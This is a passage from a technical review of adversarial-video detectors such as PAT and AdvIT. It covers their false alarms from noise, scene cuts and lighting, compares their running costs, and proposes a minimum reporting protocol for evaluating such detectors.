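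Noise could be even more of a problem for *PAT*, whose detector learns to treat frames with added Gaussian noise as adversarial. Schiappa and colleagues include Gaussian noise because dim lighting can produce it, so a camera that works well by day might keep setting off false alarms at night. The effect depends on the detector and the type of noise. The Hadamard-coded detector barely responded to Gaussian noise but got better at detecting salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black or white pixels) as that noise got stronger.

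Cuts between scenes could trigger both detectors that compare neighbouring frames. *PAT* subtracts each frame from the average of its neighbours, so the results for the two frames on either side of a cut contain half the difference between the scenes. The detector could flag both frames, one short of the three flags needed for an alarm, and a second cut could add two more. A camera flash that lasts one frame affects three of these subtractions, which is enough for an alarm if the detector flags them all. AdvIT has to build the first frame after a cut from the last frame of the previous scene, so the target model may label the real and rebuilt frames very differently.

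A detector that flagged the uniform colour shifts in the flickering attack of Pony and colleagues would also raise false alarms on ordinary changes in lighting.

Schiappa and colleagues also collected 4,708 real clips that differ from UCF-101 in ways such as lighting, scenery and viewpoint. These clips would make a good test for false alarms, but no one seems to have run an adversarial-video detector on them.

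### Running costs

Published running times are hard to compare because they come from different hardware, clip lengths and tasks. Song and colleagues timed several defences on one machine, using the same 300 clean videos from each dataset. On UCF-101, C3D took 6 milliseconds per video without a defence, 14 with SECVID and 434 with AdvIT. A 16-frame clip at 30 frames per second lasts 533 milliseconds, so C3D with AdvIT could barely keep up with one camera if each timed video was a single clip.

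Song and colleagues suggest saving time by running SECVID only on videos that a lightweight detector, such as AdvIT, has already flagged. But in their measurements, AdvIT took 13 to 32 times as long as classification with SECVID, so screening videos with AdvIT would make the system much slower.

The 434 milliseconds is slightly above the range that Xiao and colleagues reported for AdvIT. VLAD's fastest time, about 110 milliseconds for 32 frames, came from an RTX 4090, the same type of graphics card that Song and colleagues used. But the two studies timed different amounts of work, so we can't conclude that VLAD is four times as fast as AdvIT.

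### A minimum reporting protocol

A paper that proposes a detector for adversarial videos should report at least the following:

1. **Detection at low false positive rates.** Give the true positive rate at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, for whole clips and separately for each attack and target model, as well as the AUC. Testing 0.1% takes about 10,000 clean clips from separate videos. Ten false alarms among them would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.05% to 0.18%.
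2. **All clean videos.** Include those that the target model misclassifies, and give their false positive rate separately.
3. **All attempted attacks.** State how many fooled the model, how many the detector flagged, and how many did the first without the second.
4. **Other collections.** Fix the threshold on one collection and report the false positive rate on at least two others. Then reset the threshold with clean videos from each new collection and report both error rates again.
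5. **Harmless changes.** Measure false positives on the same clean clips before and after compression, changes of frame rate, noise, cuts and changes of lighting. *Reality Perception Gap* uses this design for compression, re-encoding identical videos up to 30 times so that nothing else can explain a change in the score.
6. **Identical file handling.** Save clean and adversarial clips with the same software and settings. Cakiroglu and colleagues could separate real from generated clips in one benchmark with an AUC of 0.999 just by counting the types of compressed frame in each file.
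7. **An adaptive attack.** Report the same error rates against an attacker who knows the detector.
8. **Running time.** Time the target model with and without the detector on one machine, and state the clip length.
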